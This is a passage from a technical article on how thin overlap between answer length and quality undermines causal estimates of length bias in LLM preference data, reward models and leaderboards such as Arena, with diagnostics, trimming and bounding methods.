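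In July 2026, Arena also began to measure one part of quality directly, with an optional ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking of more than two million claims from models' answers. The ranking averages the estimated accuracy of the claims in each answer, so a long answer gains nothing by making more of them. Arena describes style control as a proxy for the worry that polish will hide an answer's errors. The new ranking addresses that worry more directly, but it doesn't estimate how voters would respond if an accurate answer were longer.

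In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents that randomly assigns the model directing each session and compares the outcomes. Arena says it could extend the design to an agent's tools and instructions, which it also plans to assign at random. Its text leaderboard does not randomise answer length, so each model still determines the length of its answers.

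## How the choice of quality measure hides or removes overlap

Arena's style control measures an answer's quality by the identity of the model that wrote it. This coarse measure treats all of a model's answers as equally good, even though a model may write more when it has more to explain. Counting the points in each answer would remove this confounding. But if the model writes about 20 words per point, the count also predicts the answer's length, and few comparisons remain between answers with different lengths but the same count.

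### Finer measures predict length better

*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes this trade-off for observational studies in general. Researchers often adjust for as many variables as they can, because any of them might be a confounder. But the more variables they include, the closer those variables come to perfectly predicting who received the treatment.

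Many weak predictors can do this as well as one strong one. Suppose a checklist compares two responses on separate items, such as which one gives the better example. Each item favours the longer response 70% of the time, independently of the others. We can then guess which response is longer by counting which one wins more items:

| Items on the checklist | Correct guesses | Comparisons where the chance that the first response is longer stays between 10% and 90% |
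|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 100% |
| 5 | 84% | 44% |
| 9 | 90% | 25% |
| 25 | 98% | 4% |

D'Amour and colleagues prove that strict overlap limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ. Strict overlap means that the probability of treatment, given the adjustment variables, always lies between some η and 1 − η. Suppose an analyst scores responses on p aspects of quality, each with a standard deviation of 1 and uncorrelated with the others within each group. If η is 0.1 and the groups are equal in size, the average difference between the groups can be at most 2.67/√p, which is 0.84 with ten scores and 0.27 with a hundred. The limit need not shrink this way if the scores are strongly correlated, as rubric items may be when they all reflect one overall impression.

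Another of their results limits how many comparisons would remain if an analyst discarded those without overlap. The share of cases with a treatment probability between 10% and 90% is at most ten times the error rate of the best possible prediction of treatment. If we guess that the document written to the higher standard is the longer one, we are wrong in only 0.7% of comparisons in the legal dataset. So at most about 7% of the comparisons, or 110 of the 1,530, could have a probability in that range. Adding more quality measures can only lower this limit.

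D'Amour and colleagues note, however, that an analyst needs overlap only in a summary of the variables that captures all their influence on the outcome. If raters ignore 20 of the 25 items on the checklist, the analyst can adjust for only the other five and keep 44% of the comparisons in range instead of 4%, but it is hard to identify those five.

The most detailed possible measure of quality is the text itself, which determines its length. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns that when someone is certain to receive a treatment, it may not be meaningful to imagine their outcome without it. Similarly, we can't meaningfully ask how raters would respond to the same text if it were 200 words longer.

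### Apparent and real violations

Gui and Veitch argue that adjusting for the full text may only appear to violate positivity. In their example about polite and rude emails, some of the wording just expresses politeness, and the analyst need not adjust for it. If the email's topic is the only confounder, there is overlap where the analyst needs it, because people write both polite and rude emails on most topics. The violation would be real if topic determined tone, for instance if every complaint were rude and every other email polite.

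The analyst doesn't know in advance which parts of a text are confounders, so Gui and Veitch use a language model to summarise them:

1. Train the model to make two predictions for each email, one of the outcome if it is polite and one of the outcome if it is rude. The model learns each prediction only from emails of that kind.
2. Keep the two predictions as the only adjustment variables and discard the text.
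3. Estimate the probability that an email is polite from those two numbers.
4. Combine the predictions and the probabilities into one estimate.

The combined estimate is:

effect = (1/n) × [sum over polite emails of (Y − Q) − sum over rude emails of (Y − Q) × g/(1 − g)]

Here n is the number of polite emails, Y is the actual outcome, Q is the predicted outcome if the email is rude, and g is the estimated probability that it is polite. The first sum compares the actual outcomes of polite emails with the model's predictions for them had they been rude. The second corrects for the model's errors on rude emails, giving more weight to those that resemble polite ones. A rude email with g = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with g = 0.99 gets a weight of 99, so a few emails can dominate the correction when overlap is limited.

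Combining the predictions with the probabilities helps because the error in the result depends on the product of their errors. If both errors are fairly small, their product is much smaller.

Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products. The treatment was whether a review gave five stars or only one or two, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. They simulated the outcomes with a known true effect of either 0 or 1. They set the share of five-star reviews at 60% for CDs and 80% for other products, so the confounder left plenty of overlap.

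Across eight settings, the method's average bias ranged from 0.002 to 0.114. Using the outcome predictions alone gave a bias of 0.076 to 0.563, and was better in only one setting. The method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 57% to 87% of the time, compared with 0% to 2% for the predictions alone. Gui and Veitch attribute the shortfall from 95% to inaccurate outcome predictions, since coverage was close to 95% in the simulations where those predictions were most accurate. Coverage also depended on how the probabilities were estimated in the third step, and was only 0% to 39% with a nearest-neighbour method.

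Among complaints that consumers had sent to a US financial regulator, polite ones were about 4 percentage points less likely to receive a response within 15 days. The same method, however, estimated that politeness made a timely response 20 points more likely. That direction is plausible, though nobody knows the true effect.

In a later, less encouraging test, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, applied the method to Amazon reviews of health products, with positive rather than negative wording as the treatment. Only 2% to 6% of the reviews had an estimated treatment probability between 0.1 and 0.9. In a set of consumer complaints, where the treatment was hedged rather than confident wording, 71% did. In theory, the two predictions depend only on the confounding parts of the text, but a trained network's predictions can apparently still reveal the treatment.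 Redundant wording can also reduce overlap. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* simulates a treatment that depends on one hidden factor with good overlap, then replaces that factor with many indirect indicators. As the number of indicators grows, more of the estimated probabilities approach 0 or 1.

Neubrander and colleagues suggest hiding the words that define the treatment while the network learns from the text, so that "I loved this book" and "I hated this book" look the same. With this method, 87% to 98% of the Amazon reviews fell in the range from 0.1 to 0.9, and the estimates were the most accurate in three of four settings. But they also penalised the network for leaving that range, which partly explains the high percentages.

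### When thoroughness fixes length

In these tests, both treatments were possible given the confounding parts of the text. Gui and Veitch assume this explicitly because their proof requires it. If thoroughness determines length, the positivity violation is real. The analyst can't discard thoroughness as they could a polite phrase, because it is a confounder.

The method might not reveal the problem. Suppose the longer response comes first in half of the 1,000 comparisons in which it is always one point better and wins 70% of the time. A comparison is treated if its first response is the longer one. The model's only data on treatment come from comparisons in which the first response was also better, and it won 70% of those. The simplest prediction that fits is that the first response has a 70% chance of winning every comparison under treatment and, for the same reason, a 30% chance without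 it.

All 1,000 comparisons now have the same two predictions, so the estimated probability of treatment is 50% for each and overlap looks perfect. The estimated effect of being longer is a 40-percentage-point increase in a response's chance of winning, with a 95% interval of about 34 to 46. This estimate includes any effect of quality, as it would in a regression if the software dropped quality.

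Gui and Veitch say that an analyst can easily tell when identification fails, provided the two predictions are accurate. But here, one of the two predictions for every comparison concerns a combination of length and quality that never occurs, so the data can't show whether that prediction is accurate.

Hiding words works only if some words express the treatment and nothing else. If longer responses added only preamble and repetition, an analyst could delete that material and adjust for the rest. But if the extra 200 words are advice, deleting them also deletes content the analyst wants to hold fixed. Neubrander and colleagues prove that removing the treatment's own wording preserves whatever overlap the true confounders have, but removing it can't create overlap where the confounders have none.

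They also tried erasing from a simple summary of the text everything that predicted the treatment. This restored overlap almost completely, but it also erased the confounders, which predict the treatment too, so the estimates returned to their unadjusted values. Erasing everything that predicts length would also remove thoroughness.

Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, call the missing condition separability, meaning that neither the treatment nor the confounding features completely determines the other. They point out that most earlier work, including Gui and Veitch's, assumes without saying so that the treatment does not completely determine the confounding features. Their method has a language model generate the texts, then adjusts for confounders using that model's internal representation of the texts. In simulations with biographies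 of political candidates, it was more accurate than Gui and Veitch's method. But no representation can separate length from coverage if texts have 240 words exactly when they contain twelve points.

### How noisy scores create false overlap

An inaccurate quality measure can make overlap appear where there is none. Suppose every extra point of true quality comes with exactly 200 extra words, and the quality gap has a standard deviation of one point. Raters care only about quality, and each point adds 0.85 to the log-odds of winning. A rubric scorer measures the quality gap with a random error that has a standard deviation of half a point.

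A score's reliability is the share of its variance that reflects the true value. Here it is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, which Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) describe in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* as conventionally acceptable for psychological scales.

True quality and length are perfectly correlated, so these data can't separate their effects. But the correlation between the score and length is only √0.8, or about 0.89, which gives a variance inflation factor of 5. In about 15% of comparisons, the longer response has the lower score, although its true quality is never lower. An analyst who checked these figures would probably conclude that overlap was adequate.

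A regression on length and the score then attributes the whole effect of quality to length. Length is a perfect measure of true quality in these data and the score is an imperfect one, so the score adds nothing once the regression includes length. With enough data, the estimated effect of 200 words approaches 0.85 and the effect of the score approaches zero. The longer of two equally good responses appears to win 70% of the time, when it really wins 50%. More data only narrows the 95% interval around the wrong value. The interval is typically about 63% to 76% with 1,000 comparisons and 68% to 72% with 10,000.

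The same error occurs to a lesser degree when length and quality are not perfectly correlated. If r is the correlation between length and true quality, and k is the reliability of the score, a linear regression credits this share of quality's effect to length:

r(1 − k) / (1 − kr²)

The share compares effects per standard deviation, and length again has no effect of its own.

| Correlation between length and true quality | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.95 | Reliability 0.99 |
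|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 51% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.98 | 85% | 56% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the regression has no unique solution if the score is perfectly reliable, but any measurement error gives it a unique, wrong one. When reliability is very high, the wide confidence interval is at least some warning. The variance inflation factor is 100 at a reliability of 0.99, but at 0.8 the interval is narrow enough to look informative.

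Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the association. They then simulated 120 days of data, replacing the temperature with people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4. The association remained statistically significant in 92% of the simulations. They recommend models that account for the reliability of each measure. In the example with length and quality, such a correction divides the observed correlation of 0.89 by √0.8 and recovers the true correlation of 1. The analyst would then know that the data contain no overlap, but would still have no estimate of the effect of length.

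The legal dataset could mislead an analyst in the same way. GPT-5.4 chose the document written to the higher standard only about 60% of the time. Using its verdicts as the quality measure would raise the share of discordant comparisons from 0.7% to about 40%. Overlap would look excellent, but nearly all of those discordant comparisons would be GPT-5.4's mistakes if the intended levels reflect true quality.

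### Reward models trained with little or no overlap

A reward model takes the full text as input and must learn which features matter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran two experiments to test how well it does this when the features rarely vary independently.

The first is the earlier experiment on truthfulness and instruction-following, which took both scores from the public dataset UltraFeedback. A formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters determined the winner of each comparison. The reward models were trained only on the texts and the winners. The four training sets had 15,000 comparisons each and differed in the correlation between the truthfulness gap and the instruction-following gap. The models were then tested on new comparisons like those in training, and on others in which the two features favoured different responses.

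| Correlation in training | Training comparisons in which the features disagree | Accuracy on familiar comparisons | Accuracy when the features disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The second column uses a formula from the paper that assumes normally distributed gaps, so the real shares may differ somewhat. These comparisons are the informative ones, because a response that is better on both features wins whatever the weights are.

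Accuracy was lower on disagreeing comparisons even when the features were uncorrelated in training. This may be because the two features partly cancel out, leaving a smaller difference for the model to detect. The change down each column is therefore a better guide to the effect of thin overlap. Such correlations also occur in practice. For example, the correlation across UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63.

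Even at a correlation of 0.9, the features disagreed in roughly 2,000 of the 15,000 training comparisons, so this is only a near-violation of positivity. The share is far smaller in the legal dataset.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's second experiment included a case with no overlap. It used an Anthropic dataset in which some prompts ask for help and others try to provoke harmful answers. In the original data, raters judged the first kind only for helpfulness and the second only for harmlessness. The experiment used a version with synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as which of two answers to an ordinary request for help was more harmless. This let them vary how often the rater's objective matched the type of prompt.

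They trained three designs on 30,000 comparisons each. The base design received the objective as an extra input. The second had a separate output for each objective. The third added a penalty for internal features that gave the objective away, because such features would also tend to reveal the type of prompt. The table gives their accuracy on comparisons where the objective did not match the prompt:

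| Matched comparisons in training | Base design | Separate outputs | Separate outputs with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

With no mismatched comparisons in training, all three designs scored below 55% on mismatched comparisons, where chance is 50%, but 64% to 68% on matched ones. The more elaborate designs helped only when training included some mismatched comparisons. The design with the penalty was 3 points more accurate than the base design when 10% of training comparisons were mismatched, and 1.4 points less accurate when none were. The overlap in this experiment is between objectives and prompts rather than between length and quality, so the exact figures don't carry over to length.

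## How to diagnose thin overlap in a preference dataset

Thin overlap rarely shows in a fitted model's output, so an analyst has to look for it in the data. The first five of the seven steps below need only the length gaps and quality gaps, so a developer can complete them before paying anyone to choose between the responses.

### 1. Fix the quality measure and the length gap

Whether positivity holds depends on the question being asked, so the analyst should first write that question down. For example, how often would a response win if it were 200 words longer than its rival and equally good by the rubric? Choosing the quality measure before checking overlap also keeps the analyst from picking the one with the best overlap, which may be the noisiest. When lawyers scored Yang and colleagues' legal documents against rubrics, the scores put the documents in the intended order only about 54%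 of the time, so using them would create even more false overlap than using GPT-5.4's verdicts.

The analyst also has to decide how close a comparison must be to the target to count as evidence about it. In *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, Ring and Schomaker (2025) have the analyst choose the distance at which an observation is worth half as much as one exactly at the target. Each observation then gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the sum of the weights is the number of effective data points near the target. For researchers who don't know the right distance, they suggest half a standard deviation for the treatment and one standard deviation for each adjustment variable, then halving both as a worst case.

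This rule overstates the overlap in the 1,000 comparisons with ten discordant ones. All of them have the right length gap, but each is one rubric point, or about one standard deviation, away from equal quality, so each counts as half. That gives 500 effective data points at equal quality, although no comparison has equal quality. The worst case gives 62. Both totals would be the same with no discordant comparisons, because they depend on how far the comparisons are from equal quality and not on which side they fall. A total near zero is a sign of thin overlap, but a high total may only mean that the rule's distance was set too wide.

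### 2. Count the comparisons that separate length from quality

Next, tabulate the comparisons by length gap and quality gap, with the longer response listed first. With all the length gaps in a single band, the two running examples look like this:

| Dataset | Longer response better | About equal in quality | Longer response worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 990 | 0 | 10 |
| Legal documents | about 1,519 | 0 | about 11 |

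Overlap is thin when the last two columns are nearly empty. A full table would also divide the comparisons by length gap, since a discordant comparison with a gap of 20 words is weak evidence about a gap of 200. Wide quality bands can mislead. If "about equal" covers differences of up to half a point, the longer response may still be slightly better in most of that column's comparisons.

The analyst should repeat the count for each type of prompt. Suppose 500 comparisons come from prompts that ask for an explanation, where the longer response is always better, and 500 come from prompts that ask for brevity, where it is always worse. Half the comparisons are discordant, but length perfectly predicts quality within each type. Combining the types separates the two effects only if raters treat length the same way in both, which is doubtful when one type asks for brevity. The legal dataset has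 16 transactional tasks and 14 litigation tasks. Even if its discordant comparisons are split evenly between them, each type has only about six.

Such tables become unwieldy when there are many variables, as Porter (2011), in *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, points out. A tree search can look for the empty regions instead. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses* (2026) explains one such algorithm, called PoRT, for positivity regression trees. To use it on preference data, we could list the better response first and record whether it is also the longer one. PoRT then works as follows:

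1. It takes one variable, such as the topic or the language of the prompt, and repeatedly splits the comparisons into groups that differ as much as possible in how often the better response is longer.
2. It flags any sizable group in which the better response is almost always longer, or almost never.
3. It repeats the search with pairs of the remaining variables, then with trios, up to a limit that the analyst sets.

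If PoRT is limited to three variables per group, it can't find a gap that takes four to describe. The analyst also has to choose how large and how unbalanced a group must be before the algorithm flags it.

### 3. Predict the length gap from the quality gap

Sorting comparisons into bands loses detail that predicting the treatment keeps. *An End-to-End Pipeline for Causal ML with Continuous Treatments* (2026) describes a procedure for continuous treatments. The analyst estimates the distribution of the prediction's residuals given the background variables, then calculates the probability that the treatment falls in the range of interest.

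Suppose the length difference between two responses grows by 200 words on average for each point of difference in quality, and the remaining variation in length difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 60 words. About 1.2% of comparisons between equally good responses would then differ by 150 to 250 words. If the standard deviation were 30 words, fewer than one in a million would.

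Bao and Schomaker (2025), in *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations*, summarize these distributions for a whole population. For each combination of background variables, they find the highest-density range of treatments that contains, say, 95% of the probability. Their non-overlap ratio is the share of the population for whom a given treatment lies outside that range. In the example with a spread of 60 words, the range for a response that is one point better is 82 to 318 extra words, which includes 200. For an equally good response, the range is −118 to +118, which excludes 200. If the quality gap has a standard deviation of one point, a length gap of +200 is out of range for about 72% of comparisons. The ratio matters less here than the range at equal quality, because a dataset could have a low overall ratio and still have no support at equal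 quality.

These calculations rely on a fitted curve where data are scarce. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) plots the estimated probability of quitting smoking for people in the survey mentioned earlier, where none of the four white women aged 66 quit. The probabilities run from 0.044 to 0.759, and the curves for quitters and non-quitters almost coincide, so overlap looks good. A model that smooths over age will not show a gap at a single age. The paper cautions that such a plot neither proves structural positivity nor establishes a structural violation.

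### 4. Convert the leftovers to an effective sample size

The effective sample size of n comparisons is n(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in length that quality predicts. This is roughly how many comparisons would estimate the effect of length equally well if length and quality were uncorrelated.

The calculation is simplest if we record only which response is longer and which is better. With d discordant comparisons out of n, and the responses in random order, the correlation between the two is 1 − 2d/n. Squaring this gives:

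n(1 − R²) = 4d(1 − d/n)

When discordant comparisons are rare, the effective sample size is about four times their number. It is about 40 for the 1,000 comparisons and about 43 for the 1,530 legal comparisons.

This formula assumes the comparisons are independent, but the legal ones are not. Each lawyer compared the same three documents in pairs, so one unusually short "excellent" document could produce two discordant comparisons. Lawyers and tasks also recur. It helps to count the different documents, tasks and raters in the discordant comparisons, because the true effective size is below 43 if there are only a few of each.

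A straight-line prediction can also make overlap look better than it is. Suppose the length gap is always proportional to the cube of the quality gap, and the quality gaps are spread evenly around zero. The quality gap then determines the length gap exactly, so there is no overlap. But a straight line predicts only 84% of the variation in the length gap, so the formula gives 1,000 comparisons an effective size of 160. A more flexible prediction would correct this error, but not the false overlap that comes from noisy quality scores.

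### 5. Check whether the target lies inside the data

One of King and Zeng's tests for extrapolation uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data. If we plot length gap against quality gap, a rubber band stretched around the points would trace the hull's outline. A prediction for a target outside the hull is an extrapolation.

In the invented example, one response is 200 words longer and one rubric point better in all 990 ordinary comparisons, so these comparisons all lie at the same point. Without the discordant comparisons, the convex hull contains only that point and excludes the target, a 200-word difference at equal quality. Adding a single discordant comparison, in which one response is 200 words longer and one rubric point worse, extends the hull to a line segment that contains the target.

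Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because one scoring error can be enough to pass and the inside of the hull may contain no data. In the legal dataset, the largest length gap is 3,171 words. If we treat the three intended levels as evenly spaced, the hull includes a gap of 1,000 words at equal quality, even if no weaker document was more than a few words longer than the stronger one in its pair.

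The analyst should put the longer response first in every comparison before drawing the hull. Otherwise, the order in which responses were entered can widen the hull. Suppose the longer response is always 200 words longer and one, two or three points better. If half of the comparisons are entered in the opposite order, the hull includes a 100-word difference at equal quality, even though the longer response was better in every comparison. Adding quality scores makes targets more likely to fall outside the hull. With a dozen separate rubric items, nearly every target does, and the test no longer distinguishes mild extrapolation from severe.

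### 6. Refit with other functional forms

The remaining steps use the raters' choices. The analyst fits several reasonable models and compares their estimates at the target. One model might use a straight line in quality, another might use a separate term for each rubric level, and a third might use the relative difference in length instead of the number of words. If the models fit the data about equally well but disagree at the target, the estimate depends on the choice of model, as with the two models that gave 63% and 50% at equal quality.

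Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because they can share the same mistake. Ring and Schomaker simulated data with two groups of people and estimated the effect of a continuous treatment with two methods. In one scenario, both methods did well at a dose that only one group had received. They attribute this to luck, since the trend at other doses happened to continue there. When the doses of the two groups did not overlap at all, both estimates were far from the true effect.

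Porter describes a further check, the parametric bootstrap, in a chapter based on earlier work with Petersen and colleagues. The analyst treats the fitted model as the truth, simulates many datasets from it, and applies the same estimation method to each. Because the true effect in the simulated data is known, any consistent error reveals bias. But the simulated data follow the fitted model, so the check can't reveal that the model has the wrong form. It also tends to underestimate the bias it does measure. In one of Porter's simulations, it detected only about a third of the true bias for three of the four estimation methods, and 58% for the fourth.

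### 7. Drop the most influential comparisons

If an estimate depends on a handful of choices, removing them will change it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested leaderboards this way in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*. Trying every possible set of votes would take too long, so they approximated how much each vote affects the difference between two models' scores. They then removed the most influential votes and refit the Bradley–Terry model.

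| Source of the votes | Votes removed to change the top model | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, a GPT-4 model lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Rankings based on bootstrap confidence intervals were also sensitive. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions. They confirmed every reversal they report by refitting, but the approximation may have missed others that need even fewer votes.

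These reversals are not evidence of thin overlap. The GPT-4 model that rose to first place had appeared in more comparisons than any other model, and top models often have very similar scores. Diagnosing overlap requires checking which comparisons matter as well as how many there are.

In the invented example, the longer response has four wins in discordant comparisons. Removing two of them lowers the estimate from 55.5% to 47%, which reverses the conclusion about length. We would have to remove 248 ordinary wins to bring the estimate below 50%.

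Datasets with the least overlap pass this test. If there are no discordant comparisons and the software attributes the whole effect to length, the estimate is 70%, and we would have to remove 401 of the longer response's 700 wins to bring it below 50%. The estimate is stable because the dataset has none of the comparisons that could have changed it.

### Why there is no universal threshold

For continuous treatments, Bao and Schomaker explain that a fixed density cut-off for inadequate overlap doesn't carry over from one study to another, because the density depends on the units. A density of 0.001 per word is the same as 0.02 per sentence of 20 words, so a cut-off of 0.01 would reject the overlap if length is measured in words and accept it if length is measured in sentences.

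An effective sample size doesn't have this problem, but how large it must be depends on the size of the effect to be detected. With about 40 effective comparisons, the interval in the example ran from 40% to 70%. That is precise enough to detect an 80% win rate for longer responses at equal quality, but not a 55% win rate. Detecting 55% would take at least 400 effective comparisons, or about 14,000 legal comparisons like the existing ones. Yang and colleagues value the attorneys' time for the 1,530 choices and a similar number of rubric scores at about $48,500.

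The required overlap also depends on how much the analyst trusts the model. An analyst who knew that the effects of length and quality are additive could work with fewer discordant comparisons than one who had to test that assumption.

### Why a narrow confidence interval is not enough

A wide interval warns of thin overlap, but a narrow one doesn't show that overlap is adequate. In the example, removing the ten discordant comparisons and dropping quality from the regression narrows the interval from 40–70% to 67–73%, even though those comparisons were the only direct evidence for separating the effects of length and quality. Porter describes the same pattern in methods that give extra weight to people who received a rare treatment. A few such people make the estimate highly variable, but with none, the variance can fall while the bias grows quickly.

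The usual standard error formulas can also understate the uncertainty when only a few informative cases remain. Porter analyzed 401 changes of HIV treatment to estimate how a mutation present in about 1% of them affected patients' response to a drug. With one method, the mutation's estimated effect was a 2.85 increase in viral load on a log scale, with a standard error of 0.14. Repeating the analysis on resampled data gave a standard error of 2.77, so the data couldn't establish whether the mutation raised or lowered the viral load.

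Tran, Petersen and colleagues (2023) warn in *Robust variance estimation and inference for causal effect estimation* that bootstrap intervals can also be too narrow when overlap is thin. Rare combinations account for much of the true uncertainty, and a sample may contain none of them. They propose a variance estimate that becomes very large when the fitted probability of a treatment is close to zero. In their simulations, intervals based on this estimate were, if anything, too wide.

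The economist Christoph Rothe points out that, in practice, some subgroups contain too few observations for the bell-curve approximation behind most confidence intervals to be reliable. He calls the number of observations in a subgroup its "local sample size". In the example, the local sample size for discordant comparisons is ten, so even the interval from 40% to 70% is only a rough guide.

### Restricting the question

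If overlap is too thin to answer the original question, the analyst may still be able to answer a narrower one by trimming the dataset to comparisons in which length is not too predictable. The analyst estimates the probability that the better response is the longer one and discards comparisons where that probability is, say, below 10% or above 90%. *Evaluating Positivity Methods in Causal Inference*, a blog post by the software company Dataiku, calls this propensity thresholding and cites Crump and colleagues (2009), who studied it.

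If quality is the only variable used to predict length, the probability is 99% for every comparison in the invented example and 99.3% for every comparison in the legal dataset, so trimming would discard them all, including the discordant ones.

But suppose the ten discordant comparisons in the invented example all come from a group of 40 yes-or-no questions in which the better response is longer 75% of the time. Trimming then keeps these 40 comparisons and discards the other 960. If the win rates in the group are still 70% and 40%, the estimate stays at 55.5%, and its interval widens only slightly, from 40–70% to 37–72%, because the discarded comparisons had contributed almost nothing.

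Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2018) proposed a more gradual approach, called overlap weights. Each comparison gets a weight equal to the estimated probability of the arrangement that did not occur. If the better response had an 80% chance of being longer, a comparison in which it is longer gets a weight of 0.2, and one in which it is shorter gets 0.8. If this chance is 80% for half of the prompts in a dataset and 99% for the other half, the first half receives about 94% of the total weight. Aronow and Samii showed that ordinary regression weights comparisons in much the same way, so its estimate also mainly reflects the prompts with more overlap, even if the analyst did not choose to focus on them.

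With either method, the estimate describes only comparisons in which the better response could plausibly have been either the longer or the shorter one. Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) warn that such estimates may not represent the population that policymakers care about. Likewise, a developer who worries about padded legal memos will learn little from yes-or-no questions, where raters may be much less patient with extra words.

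The comparisons left after trimming may also be unusual in the same ways as the discordant ones that dominate a regression. Errors in the quality scores make length look less predictable, so trimming can preferentially keep the prompts on which the quality measure is least reliable. A sample of these comparisons is worth rereading before anyone relies on them.

The cut-off for trimming can also affect the result. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* studies a related practice, capping very large weights, and finds that aggressive caps usually increase bias. It recommends repeating the analysis with a range of caps, and the same precaution makes sense for trimming.

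Finally, the analyst can keep all the comparisons and estimate the effect of a smaller length gap. Bao and Schomaker do this case by case, using the target treatment where the data support it and the nearest supported value where they don't. In the example with a spread of 60 words, the largest supported gap at equal quality is about 118 words, so the analyst would estimate the effect of 118 extra words instead of 200. To scale that estimate up to 200 words, the analyst would have to assume that the last 82 words have the same effect per word as the first 118, and the data contain almost no comparisons that could confirm this.

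## What bounds and rewritten responses can establish

An analyst who would rather not extrapolate from 118 words to 200 can still answer the original question with the range of win rates that the data and the stated assumptions allow. If the range is too wide to be useful, someone has to write the missing responses and show them to raters.

### Ranges without a fitted model

In the 1,000 comparisons, the longer response is always 200 words longer and one rubric point better. No rater judged two equally good responses of different lengths, so without further assumptions, the longer response in such a pair could win anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. Adding ten discordant comparisons would not change this, because the responses in those also differ in quality.

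A worst-case bound replaces each unknown outcome with its lowest possible value, then with its highest. The bound is narrower if only part of a dataset lacks overlap and the goal is to estimate the average effect over the whole dataset. In *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025) estimate the effect where there is overlap and apply worst-case values only to the rest. The width of their range equals the share of the data without overlap.

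Suppose the ten discordant comparisons all come from 40 yes-or-no questions, as in the trimming example, and the better response is always longer in the other 960 comparisons. We want to estimate how much more often the better response would win if it were 200 words longer than its rival instead of 200 words shorter. When it is longer, it wins 70% of the time. When it is shorter, it wins 60% of the time on the 40 questions, but its win rate in the other 960 comparisons is unknown. Its average win rate when shorter is therefore between 2.4% and 98.4%, so the effect is between −28 and +68 percentage points. That range is 96 points wide because 96% of the comparisons lack overlap.

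Such a range can exclude zero only if the share of comparisons without overlap is small relative to the effect. In the legal dataset, at most about 7% of comparisons have overlap by the earlier cut-offs of 10% and 90%, so the range would be at least about 93 points wide.

The method works better when overlap fails for only a few cases. In Susmann and colleagues' simulations of such data, it gave shorter and more reliable intervals than ordinary estimates. It also still addresses the original question. *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (2021) points out that trimming and overlap weights change the question whenever effects vary.

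### Assuming that better quality never hurts

The range narrows considerably under the modest assumption that, at any given length gap, improving a response's quality never lowers its chance of winning. In the example with ten discordant comparisons, the longer response won 40% of the time when it was one point worse and 70% when it was one point better. At equal quality, it must therefore win between 40% and 70% of the time. Without the discordant comparisons, which supply the lower limit, the range would be 0% to 70%.

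*More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* studies assumptions of this type. The average response is the same at every value of a traditional instrumental variable, but it may change in one direction across the values of a monotone one. Here, the quality gap is the monotone instrumental variable.

Manski (1997), in *Monotone Treatment Response*, considers outcomes that move in only one direction as the treatment increases. In preference data, this could mean that extra length never lowers a response's chance of winning. Two responses of equal length and quality each win half the time, so the longer of two equally good responses would win at least half the time. But this assumes that raters don't dislike length, which is part of what we wanted to find out.

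| Assumption | Win rate at equal quality, ten discordant comparisons | Win rate at equal quality, none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| Better quality never hurts | 40–70% | 0–70% |
| Neither better quality nor extra length hurts | 50–70% | 50–70% |
| Log-odds are linear in quality | 55.5% | Anything between 0% and 100% |

These ranges don't include sampling error. The lower limit of 40% comes from only ten choices and has a 95% interval of 12% to 74%. The upper limit of 70% has an interval of 67% to 73%. Including both sources of error widens the range from 40%–70% to about 12%–73%.

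The earlier regression also had an interval of 40% to 70%, but only by coincidence. That interval measured sampling error around 55.5%, and more discordant comparisons would shrink it towards a single number. The range from the quality assumption would stay at 40% to 70% with any number of discordant comparisons, as long as the two win rates stayed the same.

For responses on the diagonal line, the assumption excludes the rule 4.4 × length − 2.4 × quality, because that rule penalises quality. It allows all three original scoring rules. The padded response can then beat the plain one at most 73% of the time, but the assumption sets no lower limit.

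### How the assumption could fail

Data can sometimes contradict the assumption. If the longer response had won nine of the ten discordant comparisons, the lower limit would be 90% and the upper limit 70%, and no win rate could satisfy both. If the dataset contains several quality gaps at the same length gap, the win rate should rise as the quality gap grows. The earlier example with gaps of one, two and three points passes this test, with win rates of 67%, 70% and 73%, but that doesn't show what the win rate would be at a quality gap of zero.

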